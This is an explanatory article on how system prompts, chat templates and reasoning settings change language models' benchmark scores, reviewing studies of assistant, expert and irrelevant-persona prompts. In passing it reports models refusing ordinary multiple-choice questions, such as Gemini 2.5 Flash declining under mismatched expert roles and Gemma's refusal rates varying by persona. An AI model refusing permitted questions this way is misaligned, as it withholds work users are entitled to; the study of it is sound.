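# How system prompts change the measured knowledge of language models

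## What a system prompt is and how it enters a test score

A large language model is a program that continues text. Chat products such as ChatGPT and Claude use that ability to hold a conversation, in which a person types a message and the model writes a reply. The system prompt is text placed before the conversation, and the person usually never sees it. A developer, or a researcher running a test, writes it to set the model's role or rules. It can be many pages long or a single sentence such as "You are a helpful assistant", which counts as an assistant prompt.

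Researchers measure what a model knows by giving it domain-knowledge questions (questions with a checkable answer from a field like medicine, law or chemistry) and reporting the percentage it gets right. Many of them place a system prompt before every question. Some use the assistant prompt, and others use a role prompt (also called a "persona prompt"), which assigns the model an identity. An expert prompt is a role prompt that names a profession or field, as in "You are a physician". If such a prompt changes the score, two laboratories can test the same model on the same questions and publish different results. Prompt sensitivity is the term for changes in answers or scores that occur when the prompt changes and the question does not.

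### From the question file to the score

A multiple-choice test might include the question "Which vitamin deficiency causes scurvy?" with the options (1) vitamin A, (2) vitamin B12, (3) vitamin C and (4) vitamin D. One row of the test file holds the question, the options and the correct answer, 3.

The evaluator's program turns the row into messages, each with a role that labels its source. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, the company that hosts most openly downloadable models, lists three common roles: "system" for directions on how the model should act, "user" for the person's messages and "assistant" for the model's replies. *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2023) gives the exact wording used to test 162 personas. For most of the models, the system message contained the sentence describing the persona, and the user message contained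 a notice that a multiple-choice question would follow, the instruction "Reply with only the option number", and then the question.

In that set-up, the system message sent with the scurvy question is "You are a physician" in the expert condition and "You are a helpful assistant" in the assistant condition. For an empty system prompt, the evaluator leaves the system message blank or sends none, as Zheng and colleagues did for their control. The user message is identical in every condition.

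A model takes one continuous text as input, so a chat's list of messages has to be converted first. The chat template, a small program that comes with the model, joins the messages, puts special markers where each one begins and ends, and usually adds a final marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without that last marker, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. Formats differ even between closely related models. Hugging Face shows two models built from the same Mistral-7B base that need different markers, and warns that using the wrong ones makes performance drastically worse.

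The model then generates a response, ideally the single character "3". Answer extraction follows. This is the rule or program that finds the final answer in the response, often a search pattern that looks for a digit or letter in an expected place. If what it finds matches the correct answer, the question counts as right. Written out in full:

accuracy = (1/N) × Σ [ E(M(T(p, qᵢ))) = aᵢ ]

Here p is the system prompt, qᵢ the i-th of N questions and aᵢ its correct answer. T is the chat template, M the model with its settings, and E the extraction rule. The square bracket equals 1 when its two sides match and 0 otherwise. Zheng and colleagues used 2,410 questions, so one percentage point was about 24 questions.

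### The question sets

A few question sets recur in this literature. MMLU, short for Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding, has four-option questions on subjects from the natural sciences to business and law. MMLU-Pro is a harder revision, with up to ten options and more questions that take several steps to solve. GPQA, the "Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A Benchmark", contains biology, physics and chemistry questions that specialists wrote to be hard to answer with a web search. SuperGPQA extends the graduate-level format to 285 disciplines, including agriculture and light industry. Medical licensing questions come from, or imitate, the exams doctors must pass to practise, such as the United States Medical Licensing Examination.

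### Why "no system prompt" is ambiguous

An evaluator who sends no system message may still be testing the model with one, because the template may insert it. For example, the template of rnj-1, an open model from Essential AI, always writes the identity line "You are rnj-1, a foundation model trained by Essential AI." Jain's *update chat-template* then added a default, so the template also inserts "You are a helpful assistant." when the evaluator's system message is missing or blank. The table shows how the template handles four choices before and after that change.

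| System message the evaluator sends | What the model reads, older template | What the model reads, newer template |
|---|---|---|
| None | Identity line | Identity line and assistant prompt |
| Blank | Identity line | Identity line and assistant prompt |
| "You are a helpful assistant." | Identity line and assistant prompt | Identity line and assistant prompt |
| "You are a physician." | Identity line and expert prompt | Identity line and expert prompt |

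Under the newer template, the first three rows give the model the same text. An experiment on rnj-1 that compared an empty prompt with an assistant prompt would therefore run the same prompt twice, and any difference between the results would be noise. Before the template changed, the same script would have compared two different prompts.

This may already have affected published results. Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3's Chat Template Teaches Us* (2025) gives the default system prompt in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which ends with "You are a helpful assistant." Zheng and colleagues included Qwen2.5 in their experiment, and their control condition sent no system message. If they ran the template as it ships, their "no role" condition for Qwen2.5 contained an assistant prompt. They do not say whether they did. Qwen3, the next generation, has no such default, so the same control would leave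 it with no system prompt.

A template can also fail to add its default system prompt. In *fix-default-system-prompt*, on the model page of a system from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI, bigmoyan reported that the original template omitted the default when the conversation had no earlier messages, as is normal in a test. Moonshot merged the correction after release, so early and late testers may have measured different conditions under the same model name.

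The program that runs the model can also supply its own system prompt. In yujiepan's copy of the template for Mistral Small 4, *mistral-small-4 / chat_template.jinja*, the default system message is an empty string. LM Studio, an application for running models on one's own computer, lists the same model with a system prompt that gives its name, maker and knowledge cutoff date. Two people who leave the system prompt box empty could therefore be testing the model with different system prompts.

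An evaluator cannot inspect the final text given to a model that only its maker can run. In August 2025 the programmer Simon Willison asked GPT-5 for the date through OpenAI's API, the interface that lets software call a model. It answered correctly, even when Willison supplied his own system prompt telling it to speak French. Willison (2025), in *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, concluded that OpenAI adds a message that the developer's prompt does not replace. A complaint on OpenAI's developer forum, *TO OPENAI*, reproduced what its poster took to be the hidden text, including an instruction to avoid Markdown and LaTeX (notations for formatting and for mathematics) unless the developer asks for them. A later thread, *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, quoted a different version, which asks for concise answers. Neither text comes from OpenAI. If they are accurate,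 no evaluator using the API could have run a test without a system prompt, and the hidden prompt changed without notice.

The system prompts in consumer products are long, and they change. Anthropic publishes the prompts for its Claude apps, and its *Release Notes* describe them as the defaults for the web and mobile applications. A developer who calls Claude through the API writes their own system prompt or uses none. Willison (2026) notes that Claude Haiku 4.5 has one app prompt from October 2025 and another from January 2026. Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, compared the prompts for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 and found, among many other changes, new rules on bullet points and web searches. The Fable 5 prompt suggested one search for a single fact and five or more for complex research, while the Fable 5.1 prompt tells the model to use as many as it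 needs. This matters for measuring knowledge because a model that is allowed to look things up is taking a different test. Scores from the app and the API therefore describe different systems, even when the model's name is the same.

### Reasoning settings inside the system message

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a setting controls how much of it they write. In several of these models, the setting is part of the text the model reads.

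The format for gpt-oss, OpenAI's openly downloadable models, is the best documented. OpenAI (2025) defines five roles for it, adding "developer" and "tool" to the usual three. What most people call the system prompt goes into the developer message. The system message holds the model's identity, the dates, and a line such as "Reasoning: high". Without that line, the model reasons at the medium level. If an evaluator assembles the text by hand, starts from a high-reasoning baseline (the condition with which the others are compared), and overwrites the system message with "You are a physician", the reasoning line is lost. Any drop in accuracy would then look like an effect of the role but might only be due to shorter reasoning.

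Gemma 4, Google's family of open models, has a similar problem. According to Google's *Gemma 4 Prompt Formatting*, a special marker in the system message switches thinking on, so a hand-written replacement without the marker switches it off. For the smallest versions, Google shows that the prompt has no system message when thinking is off and gains one when it is on. Google also found that a system instruction in ordinary words to think less cut reasoning text by about 20%, although nobody had trained the model on any such setting. Including "be brief" in a role prompt would probably have some of the same effect, even if unintentionally.

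DeepSeek lists a "special system prompt" as part of the highest reasoning mode of its V4 models. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 takes its reasoning level from a separate field when developers use the company's own service, and *kimi k3 quickstart* lists the maximum as the default. For people who run the model themselves, a contributor to Moonshot AI's model page found that the formatting code writes the level into the prompt as a block of system text. The same contributor found that the code discards any message with the role "developer" without raising an error. An evaluator who put an expert prompt in such a message would report that the prompt makes no difference to Kimi K3, when in fact the model never received it.

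OpenAI's *simple-evals*, a public set of test programs with a table of results, gives a fairly clean measurement of how much the reasoning level matters, because OpenAI's reasoning models of that period took no system prompt and only the level varied. Moving o3-mini from low to high raised its GPQA score from 67.6% to 77.2%, which is more than enough to hide the effect of a one-sentence role. The gains were smaller on MMLU, from 84.9% to 86.9%, and on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, from 13.0% to 13.8%. OpenAI stopped adding new models to the table in July 2025, and newer models may respond differently.

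### Three routes from prompt to score

One way a prompt can act is by changing what the model can recall or work out. In those figures, extra reasoning helped o3-mini a lot on questions where the answer had to be derived, but hardly at all on questions that depended on recalling a fact. People who write "You are a physician" hope for this kind of effect, either better recall of medical knowledge or more careful use of it.

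A prompt can also change whether the model answers. The default text in Mistral AI's *chat template.jinja*, for the small model Ministral 3, tells it to use tools when it is unsure and, if it has none, to "clearly state that you don't have the information". This is sensible advice for a chatbot, but it lowers the score on a multiple-choice test with no penalty for guessing. If such an instruction led a model to decline 5% of the questions, and it would have got 60% of those right, its accuracy would fall by three percentage points even though its knowledge hadn't changed.

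Finally, a system prompt can change what the scorer extracts as the model's answer. Suppose the expert prompt leads the model to write "As a physician, I would say vitamin C". The answer is correct, but an extraction rule that looks for a digit finds none and marks it wrong. A rule that searches the model's working as well as its final reply could pick up an option that the model considered and then rejected. Formatting instructions like those in the reported GPT-5 text could also matter if the rule expects a bold letter or a LaTeX box. Extraction rules also vary. OpenAI notes that it adjusted the search pattern behind its GPQA figures, and NVIDIA's *simple_evals* offers one version of the GPQA questions with the ordinary set-up and another with custom patterns. Some of the prompt sensitivity in the literature comes from such scoring rules.

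All of these effects can occur at once, and some may raise the score while others lower it. A prompt that draws out longer and better reasoning may also produce replies that the scorer cannot parse. If the two effects cancel out, someone looking only at accuracy could not tell whether the prompt had changed anything.

A score therefore measures a model together with its prompt and settings, but people nearly always quote it as if it measured the model alone. OpenAI's table was more careful than most because it had a column for the prompt. An early copy, which the software index Ecosyste.ms preserves, has two rows for GPT-4 Turbo, one for a prompt labelled "chatgpt" and one for the assistant prompt. The scores were close, at 49.1% and 49.3% on GPQA and 72.2% and 73.4% on the mathematics test MATH. For other companies' models, the column says "unknown". The table lists the August 2024 version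 of GPT-4o at 88.7% on MMLU with the assistant prompt and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 88.3% with an unknown prompt, so nobody can tell from it how much of the 0.4-point gap is due to the models.

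## Experiments with the assistant role and other everyday roles

Zheng and colleagues tested whether telling a model "You are a helpful assistant", or giving it any other everyday role, changes how many factual questions it gets right. Most of the direct evidence on the assistant prompt comes from their experiment and one other.

The researchers collected 162 everyday roles. Fifty describe a relationship, such as mother, friend, classmate or boss. The other 112 are occupations, including 20 AI roles such as "assistant", "helpful assistant", "virtual assistant", "chatbot" and "AI language model". The 2,410 questions came from MMLU and covered 26 subjects in law, medicine, computer science, mathematics, politics, psychology, natural science and economics. The researchers drew 100 questions at random from each subject and dropped most of the very long ones.

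Each role appeared in four wordings. Two gave the role to the model ("You are a lawyer" and "Imagine you are a lawyer"), and two gave it to the listener ("You are talking to a lawyer" and "Imagine you are talking to a lawyer"). The listener wordings help test whether the word "lawyer" improves answers only by hinting at the topic. If so, it should help about as much when it describes the listener. With 162 roles and four wordings, each model in the main experiment answered about 1.56 million prompts, plus the control questions with no role.

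That volume is one reason the researchers used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They tested nine: Google's Flan-T5-XXL, Mistral-7B, two sizes of Meta's Llama 3 and five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The main analysis covered six of them. The researchers told the models to give only the option number, so the results apply to models answering without written reasoning.

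### What the regression measures

A model with 72 billion parameters usually answers many more questions correctly than one with 7 billion, and gaps of that size could drown out a small effect of the role. Zheng and colleagues therefore used a mixed-effects regression, a statistical method that gives each model its own starting level and then estimates what each role adds or takes away:

accuracy = control level + role effect + model offset + noise

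Suppose the control level is 60%, a strong model has an offset of +12 points, and the role "janitor" has an effect of −1 point. The regression then predicts 71% for that model in the janitor role. The regression is called "mixed" because it has two kinds of term. It estimates a separate effect for each role because the role effects are the quantities of interest. It treats the model offsets, whose individual values don't matter here, as random draws from a wider population of models.

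The control has a role effect of zero by definition, so a positive effect means the role did better than no role. Each estimate comes with a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the role did nothing. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

### No role beat the control

None of the 162 roles, including "helpful assistant", other general AI roles and professions, was significantly better than the control. Most roles had no significant effect in any given model, and those that did usually lowered accuracy, as "ecologist" did for Mistral.

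The roles affected some models more than others. Qwen2.5 was insensitive to all 162 roles at both 7 billion and 72 billion parameters, while more roles were harmful to Llama-3-70B than to the smaller Llama-3 model. Zheng and colleagues took the Llama result as a hint that roles might harm larger models more, but it comes from only one pair of models, and they found no such trend across the different sizes of Qwen2.5.

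The Qwen2.5 result is harder to interpret because the control for that family may have contained its template's default assistant prompt. In that case, the result would still show that replacing the assistant prompt with "You are a blacksmith" made no detectable difference, but it would not compare the assistant prompt with no system prompt.

The paper's sample sizes allow a rough estimate of the smallest effect the experiment could detect. In a single model, the control has 2,410 answers and each role has 9,640. If accuracy is about 60% and the regression treats every answer as a separate observation, a role must differ from the control by about two percentage points to reach significance. With six models pooled, the threshold falls to about one point. The assistant prompt could therefore improve accuracy by half a point without the experiment detecting it. A paired comparison of answers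 to the same question under both prompts would probably have detected smaller effects.

All 162 comparisons also use the same control, so they are not independent pieces of evidence. If the control happened to do unusually well on these questions, every role would look slightly worse than it is. Many roles with scores equal to the control's or slightly below it are therefore weaker evidence than their number suggests, though they don't support the idea that roles help.

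### Differences between kinds of role

Some developers have to give the model a role anyway, for reasons of style or security, so Zheng and colleagues also compared the roles with one another. Work and school roles, such as "colleague", "mentor" and "professor", did slightly better than other kinds, most clearly when compared with AI roles and occupations. This is weak evidence about the assistant prompt in particular, because the average for AI roles combines "helpful assistant" with 19 others, 15 of them specialists such as "Legal Research AI" and "Medical Diagnostic AI".

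Telling the model who it was talking to worked slightly better than telling it who it was. The difference was statistically significant but again small. It fits poorly with the usual explanation that role prompts help by making the model act as an expert, since telling the model that it *is* a lawyer should then work better than telling it that it is talking to a lawyer.

Gender-neutral relationship roles led to higher accuracy than gendered ones, but the comparison included only two neutral words, "partner" and "parent". For occupations, the researchers found no relationship between accuracy and the share of men in each job (p = 0.561), which they took from census data.

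The researchers then looked for properties of the wording that might explain why some roles do better than others. Roles with common words did somewhat better, and so did prompts that were more predictable to the model. The best predictor was the similarity in meaning between the prompt and the question, which another program measured by turning both into lists of numbers and comparing them. Its p-value was about 10⁻⁶⁴, but with so many answers even a faint relationship will produce a tiny p-value. Its correlation with accuracy was low, and the three properties together left most of the differences between roles unexplained.

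### Why the 2023 version reached the opposite conclusion

Zheng and colleagues first posted the paper on 16 November 2023 and revised it on 7 and 9 October 2024. The revised paper appeared that November in the findings volume of EMNLP, a large conference on language processing. The 2023 and 2024 versions disagree on the main question. The 2023 version concluded that "adding social roles consistently improves LLMs' performance", with the best results from interpersonal and gender-neutral roles.

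The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, reported on this earlier version. It described the benefit of roles such as "friend", and listed "AI language model" among the best roles but not "helpful assistant". People who still cite the paper as a reason to give a model a friendly role are relying on a finding that a later version replaced.

| | 2023 version | 2024 version |
|---|---|---|
| Model families | Flan-T5, LLaMA2, OPT | Flan-T5, Llama 3, Mistral, Qwen2.5 |
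| Questions | 2,457 | 2,410 |
| Roles | 162 | 162 |
| Wordings | Speaker, audience, and relationship ("You are talking to your mother") | Speaker and audience |
| Where the role goes | Inside a longer instruction (LLaMA2, OPT) or before the question (Flan-T5) | In the system message, or before the question (Flan-T5) |
| Effect of roles | Better than no role | No better than no role, sometimes worse |

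The newer models may respond less to roles, but the prompts also changed, and the wording of the earlier ones could have produced the early result. For LLaMA2 and OPT, the 2023 role prompts mentioned a "role-playing context" before the multiple-choice question and the control prompt did not, so the two conditions differed in the instruction as well as the role. In the 2024 version, the models with a system message received the same user message in both conditions.

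A test in the 2023 version fits this explanation. Zheng and colleagues picked the role that did best on one part of the questions and compared it with the control using McNemar's test, which counts only the questions answered correctly under one prompt but not the other. For LLaMA2, where the surrounding instruction also differed, the p-value was about 3 in a trillion. For Flan-T5, where the role sentence was essentially the only difference, it was 0.029, which is weak evidence after a search through 162 roles. Because these are different models, the comparison doesn't prove that the instruction caused the gap. The 2024 result is the better guide because its control is cleaner and its models are newer.

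### Picking the best role for each question

The revision kept one claim, that accuracy rises well above the control if a researcher takes, for each question, whichever role happened to give the right answer. This can look like proof that the right role gives a model access to more of its knowledge, so people would understandably want a program that finds that role automatically.

Consider three roles and four questions. "Teacher" gets questions 1 and 2 right, "friend" gets 2 and 3, and "nurse" gets 1 and 4. Each role scores 50%. A researcher who knows the answers can use "teacher" for questions 1 and 2, "friend" for 3 and "nurse" for 4, and report 100%. In symbols, let c(r, i) be 1 if role r gets question i right and 0 if it doesn't:

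best single role = max over r of [ (1/N) × Σ c(r, i) ]

best role per question = (1/N) × Σ [ max over r of c(r, i) ]

The only difference is where the maximum goes, but moving it inside the sum means that a question counts as right if any of the 162 roles gets it right. Guesswork alone can then produce a large gain. Suppose a model doesn't know the answer to a four-option question and its choice varies at random with the prompt. Ten roles give it a 94% chance of at least one correct guess, and 162 roles make a correct guess almost certain. Real answers vary much less, because a model tends to give the same answer under many roles. Zheng and colleagues compared which questions each role got right and found nearly identical results across roles in Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5. Still, any variation in which questions are answered correctly will raise the hindsight score, even if the roles didn't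 cause it.

The real test is to choose the role before seeing the answer. Zheng and colleagues tried this on the answers from Flan-T5 and LLaMA2, with several methods:

- They trained a small language model to recognise a question's subject, and then used the role from that field that had done best on the training questions. The classifier named the subject correctly 78.1% of the time, against 5.2% for random guessing.
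- They trained another classifier to predict the best role directly. It was right 33% of the time for Flan-T5 and 20% for LLaMA2, against roughly 1% or less for guessing.
- They chose the role whose wording was most similar to the question.
- They asked LLaMA2 to name the role it thought would work best and then answer in that role. Flan-T5 couldn't do this reliably, since even the best version of the request gave a usable role and answer only 63% of the time.

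The classifiers were clearly learning something, but they did not reliably improve the answers. A likely reason is that the role makes no difference on most questions, so a classifier can correctly pick a "best" role and gain nothing. Any gain has to come from the few questions where different roles produce different answers, and the pattern there may be mostly noise. The 2023 text described selection by similarity as performing about as well as choosing the role in hindsight. The 2024 abstract is less positive about automatic selection as a whole, describing predictions as "often performing no better than random selection", and concludes that the effect of each role may be largely random.

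### Thirty versions of the assistant prompt

A result for the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" might depend on its exact words. To account for this, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, asked GPT-4 for 29 paraphrases of "helpful assistant". They tested seven models with all 30 versions and compared the results with those from a prompt with no persona. Since the paraphrases mean the same thing, any spread among their scores shows how much accuracy depends on wording alone.

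The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Mixtral, Zephyr, Mistral-7B and two sizes of Google's Gemma. Only the two GPT models and Zephyr accepted a system message, so the researchers put the sentence at the start of the prompt for the others. The knowledge questions came from MMLU, this time with all 57 subjects, and from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions written to elicit popular misconceptions. A third set, BBQ, tests for social bias. The researchers always took the model's most probable next word, which removes random variation between runs.

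The assistant prompts scored close to the prompt with no persona. This agrees with Zheng and colleagues and extends their finding to two commercial models. Averaged over the seven models, the prompt with no persona also ranked first on MMLU as a whole, ahead of every ordinary persona. Its lead over the assistant prompts must be small, since the scores are so close, but there is no sign that telling a model it is an assistant helps it recall facts.

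Luz de Araujo and Roth also tested 162 ordinary personas, coincidentally the same number as Zheng and colleagues, though the lists are different. Their result looks very different too, as personas changed accuracy significantly in every model and on every question set. In GPT-3.5, the gap on TruthfulQA between the best persona, "asexual person", and the worst, "person with fascism ideology", was 38.56 percentage points. GPT-4 had the smallest gap of the seven models, averaging 4.58 points across the three question sets.

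The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because they used different kinds of personas and different statistical tests. Zheng and colleagues used mostly jobs and family relationships, while Luz de Araujo and Roth's list includes ideologies, religions, health conditions and political figures such as Fidel Castro. A model that plays a fascist may give answers it would otherwise avoid, especially on questions about false beliefs. Zheng and colleagues compared each role with the control. Luz de Araujo and Roth used Cochran's Q test to check whether all the personas could have the same accuracy, and a few personas with very low accuracy are enough to produce a significant difference. Neither result implies that an ordinary role improves on an empty prompt. Even the expert personas beat it only on some of the specialised subjects that matched their profession.

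Some of the gaps may also reflect differences in how often models refused to answer, rather than in what they knew. Gemma-7B declined to respond 28.73% of the time as a "black person" but 3.00% of the time as an "african-american person". These rates are averages over all the study's tasks, which included attitude questionnaires as well as factual questions. Refusal rates also differed among the assistant paraphrases, even though these had the same meaning.

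Luz de Araujo and Roth published the study in a journal in June 2025, but its models date from early 2024 or before.

### Newer and less direct evidence

Few studies compare an assistant prompt with an empty one on domain-knowledge questions, and there is especially little evidence for models from 2025 and 2026. *Prompt Governance?* (2026), a review of claims about system-level instructions, found that some papers report gains in accuracy, some report no measurable effect, and some report that personas make performance worse. Most of the reported gains come from prompts designed for a particular task rather than a stock sentence about being helpful. Other work uses the assistant prompt only as a baseline. *Scientific Agents* (2026), for example, compares it with long professional profiles.

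Several recent experiments are similar but don't test roles. *OpenThoughts* (2025) tested a small NVIDIA model with no system prompt and with one that told it to turn reasoning on. On the 2024 questions of AIME, an American mathematics competition, the model scored 70.0% without the system prompt and 61.3% with it. But on the 2025 questions, it scored 42.7% without the prompt and 45.3% with it. Each year has only 30 questions, so even the larger gap is fewer than three questions.

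*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) reports that a system prompt greatly changed the form of a model's answers. Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, was asked to classify comments from the Civil Comments collection. Without a system prompt or worked examples, almost none of its responses could be read as a valid answer, but with a system prompt, nearly all could. Worked examples in the prompt also fixed much of the problem, so the model could evidently do the task and had mostly been failing to answer in the expected form.

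One small student experiment compared an assistant prompt with no system prompt on MMLU-Pro. It tested two 8-billion-parameter models under eight conditions: no system prompt, a short assistant prompt with a few sentences on safety, a list of principles, a list of rules, and the combinations of these. Each condition had three runs of 100 questions. Both models were most accurate with the short assistant prompt, the opposite of what the larger studies would suggest.

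I wouldn't put much weight on it.

With 300 questions per condition and accuracy near 50%, chance alone can move a score by almost six points in either direction. Even if the eight prompts made no difference, the same one would score highest in both models one time in eight. The experiment also capped response length, and one model often reached the cap before giving an answer. The short prompt told the model to be concise, which may have helped it finish, although longer prompts containing the same sentence scored lower.

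Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, tested whether changing the system prompt affects how models use stored facts about a user. Their 500 samples put these facts in the system prompt and test whether the model brings them up where they don't belong, agrees with the user's beliefs when it should be objective, or fails to use a memory that would help. The failures were consistent across different system prompts. However, when the researchers added explicit rules about memory, an instruction to ignore memories by default reduced the misuse but also made the models worse at using the memories that mattered. These results are not evidence about knowledge, because the scoring measures how models use memories, not whether they can answer questions in medicine or law.

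## Experiments with expert roles and irrelevant personal details

People usually choose an expert prompt to fit the question, such as "You are a physician" before a medical question. The 162-role study paired most questions with unrelated roles, so its averages are weak evidence of how well a matched expert prompt works. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested matched experts directly, along with details that should make no difference, such as a name or a favourite colour.

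They first reviewed 21 papers that used roles to improve performance. Fifteen tested only OpenAI models, often without giving the version, and some did not test the models without a role, so readers could not tell whether the role had helped. Their own experiment used nine open-weight models with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters, three sizes each of Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

The 21,575 questions form 27 tasks. Fourteen of the tasks are MMLU-Pro subjects, with 12,032 questions in total. The rest come from TruthfulQA, two mathematics collections (GSM8K and MATH) and BIG-Bench, a large collection of puzzles and other tests. The role sentence came directly before the task instruction. The models always gave their most probable response, and a search pattern extracted the answer from it.

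### Three measures of what a role should do

Most earlier studies asked whether roles change accuracy. Luz de Araujo and colleagues asked whether roles change it in the way a sensible user would want. An expert in the right field should do at least as well as no role, and an irrelevant detail should have no effect. A better educated or more relevant role should beat a less educated or less relevant one. The researchers turned these expectations into three numbers, which they calculated for each model and task:

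expertise advantage = accuracy with the expert − accuracy with no role

robustness = min over irrelevant roles of [ accuracy with the role − accuracy with no role ]

fidelity = (pairs in the expected order − pairs in the reverse order) / all pairs

Suppose a model scores 60% with no role, 61% as "Yumi", 59% as "Victor" and 57% as "Fatima". Robustness is the lowest score among the names minus the score with no role, which here is −3 points. Fidelity is Kendall's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. The six education levels in the experiment, from "uneducated" to graduate level, form 15 pairs. If 12 pairs come out in the expected order and 3 in reverse, fidelity is (12 − 3)/15, or 0.6.

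The researchers wrote one expert role by hand for each task, such as "You are an expert in biology". They also had Gemma-2-27B read each question and write three expert roles for it, which they called broad, focused and niche. For a question about a cart in an elastic collision, the three roles would be experts in physics, classical mechanics and elastic collisions. The irrelevant roles used twelve names and six colours.

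### Matched experts usually made no difference

Depending on the model and the kind of expert, 78% to 100% of tasks showed no significant loss. The best result was for Llama-3.1-70B, where focused experts improved 37% of tasks and harmed none. The worst was for Gemma-2-27B, where niche experts harmed 22% of tasks and improved 11%. Tasks with no significant loss may still have had a real one. The smallest task has 200 questions, so a drop of several points there could easily go undetected.

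The doctoral thesis *Specification overfitting in NLP systems* (Luz de Araujo, 2025) reprints the study and gives the results for each model. Its percentages correspond to roughly 160 significant gains, 70 significant losses and 740 comparisons with no significant change, out of 972 comparisons (nine models, 27 tasks and four kinds of expert). If expert prompts had no effect, a threshold of 0.05 would produce about 49 significant results, split evenly between gains and losses. Chance therefore can't explain most of the gains, and it probably can't explain all of the losses.

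The average effects were small. In a regression over all models and tasks, models did significantly better with focused and niche expert roles than with no role, but not with broad or handwritten ones. Making the expert more specialized added 0.8 points per step from broad to focused to niche. Each step from an unrelated field to a related one to the right one added only 0.2, so naming the right field instead of an unrelated one added less than half a point.

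The question-specific experts also had an advantage unrelated to playing an expert. Gemma saw the question before writing the role, so the role could name the method. The researchers gave Gemma sample roles to imitate. One, for a problem about a pizza whose area grows by 44%, is "an expert in computing the area of a circle". Another, for a task in which the model must answer from a passage that contradicts real-world facts, describes an expert in using such passages "even if it contradicts your prior knowledge", which is an instruction for answering the question.

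The results on TruthfulQA support the same conclusion. The prompt "You are an expert in fact-checking" raised accuracy by 2.3 to 5.3 points in eight of the nine models. Niche expert roles, such as an expert in elephants for a question about elephants, lowered it by about three points in four models. TruthfulQA's questions tend to elicit popular misconceptions, so the fact-checking role describes the task and works as a cue to be sceptical. The niche roles specify relevant knowledge but don't include that cue.

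The largest effects appeared outside the knowledge questions. Telling a model that it was an expert in tracking shuffled objects lowered two models' scores by about 34 points on a task in which people swap items and the model must say who ends up with what. In another model, "expert in prealgebra" raised prealgebra accuracy by 17.3 points. That prompt is more likely to have changed how much working the model wrote, or whether the search pattern could find its answer, than to have taught it algebra. On MMLU-Pro subjects, nearly all the significant effects were seven points or less.

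### Names and favourite colours

Irrelevant personal details, such as "Your name is Gustavo" or "Your favorite color is green", can lower a model's accuracy. The worst name significantly lowered accuracy on 14% of tasks for the smallest Gemma model and 59% for Llama-3.1-8B. The worst colour did so on 14% to 51% of tasks, depending on the model. The largest drop was almost 30 points.

Part of this comes from the measure. Suppose names have no effect, and each prompt's score varies by chance around the same true value with a standard deviation of one point. The average difference from the baseline is then zero, but the worst of six roles is on average 1.3 points below the baseline, and the worst of twelve is 1.6 points below. Always taking the model's most probable response doesn't remove this noise, because a trivial change of wording can still change which of two almost equally probable options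 ranks first.

The significance test has the same weakness. Luz de Araujo and colleagues used a binomial test with a threshold of 0.05 and described no correction for picking the worst role first. If the comparisons were independent and each had a 2.5% chance of showing a falsely significant drop, at least one of the twelve names would show such a drop 26% of the time, and at least one of the six colours 14% of the time. The true rates are somewhat lower because all the comparisons share a baseline.

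The observed rates, averaged over the nine models, were about 37% for names and 33% for colours. Selection could therefore explain much of the result for names, but less of the result for colours.

The regression is a better check because it uses the accuracy for every name and colour instead of only the worst one. Both groups were still significantly below the baseline, but the typical loss was a few points at most, far less than 30.

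In some models, the opposite happened on 3% to 14% of tasks, where even the worst name or colour beat having no role. This is striking because chance tends to lower the worst score. It suggests that adding a sentence can matter, whatever it says. Later experiments therefore compare roles with neutral text of the same length.

The researchers also tried to reduce the influence of irrelevant details. They told models that irrelevant attributes should not affect the answer, had them answer without a role and then revise the answer in character, or did both. These methods brought the effect of names and colours closer to zero in the two models with at least 70 billion parameters. But over all nine models they did not improve robustness, and they made expert prompts less useful.

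Roles that imply ignorance had a more predictable effect. In the largest Llama and Gemma models, accuracy often rose with the education level in the prompt, and "uneducated" had the lowest average accuracy of any kind of role. Smaller models and the Qwen family mostly showed no clear order.

### The same test on commercial models

Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison in *Playing Pretend*. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 198 questions from GPQA and 300 from MMLU-Pro. They asked each question 25 times under each prompt. The expert prompts described a "world-class expert" in a named field. The baseline also had a system prompt: "You are a very intelligent assistant, who follows instructions directly."

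No expert prompt improved any model's GPQA score, even when the expert's field matched the question. On MMLU-Pro, five of the six models showed no significant gain from any expert prompt. The exception, Gemini 2.0 Flash, improved modestly with all five. The engineering expert prompt raised its score by 8.9 points (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 14.8). Gemini 2.5 Flash, from the same family, showed no such gain.

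The only significant improvement on GPQA came from telling Gemini 2.5 Flash that it was a young child who sometimes mixes things up, which raised its score by 9.8 points. The same kind of role lowered o4-mini's score. With this many combinations of model and prompt, an occasional large gain is weak evidence that a prompt helps unless the gain appears again on new questions.

One clear effect of mismatched expert roles was that Gemini 2.5 Flash often refused to answer. When Basil and colleagues gave it a role from an unrelated field, it refused in an average of 10.56 of the 25 trials per question, usually citing a lack of expertise. Each refusal counted as a wrong answer.

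### A larger loss on MMLU

In an experiment from March 2026, researchers reached a more negative conclusion about expert prompts. They tested six models: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, the larger Mixtral, and two small reasoning models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. They wrote twelve roles in three lengths, of about 5, 75 and 150 tokens (the word fragments that models read). The shortest mathematics role is "You are a mathematician." The longest is a paragraph about a rigorous mathematician who double-checks every step and watches for sign errors.

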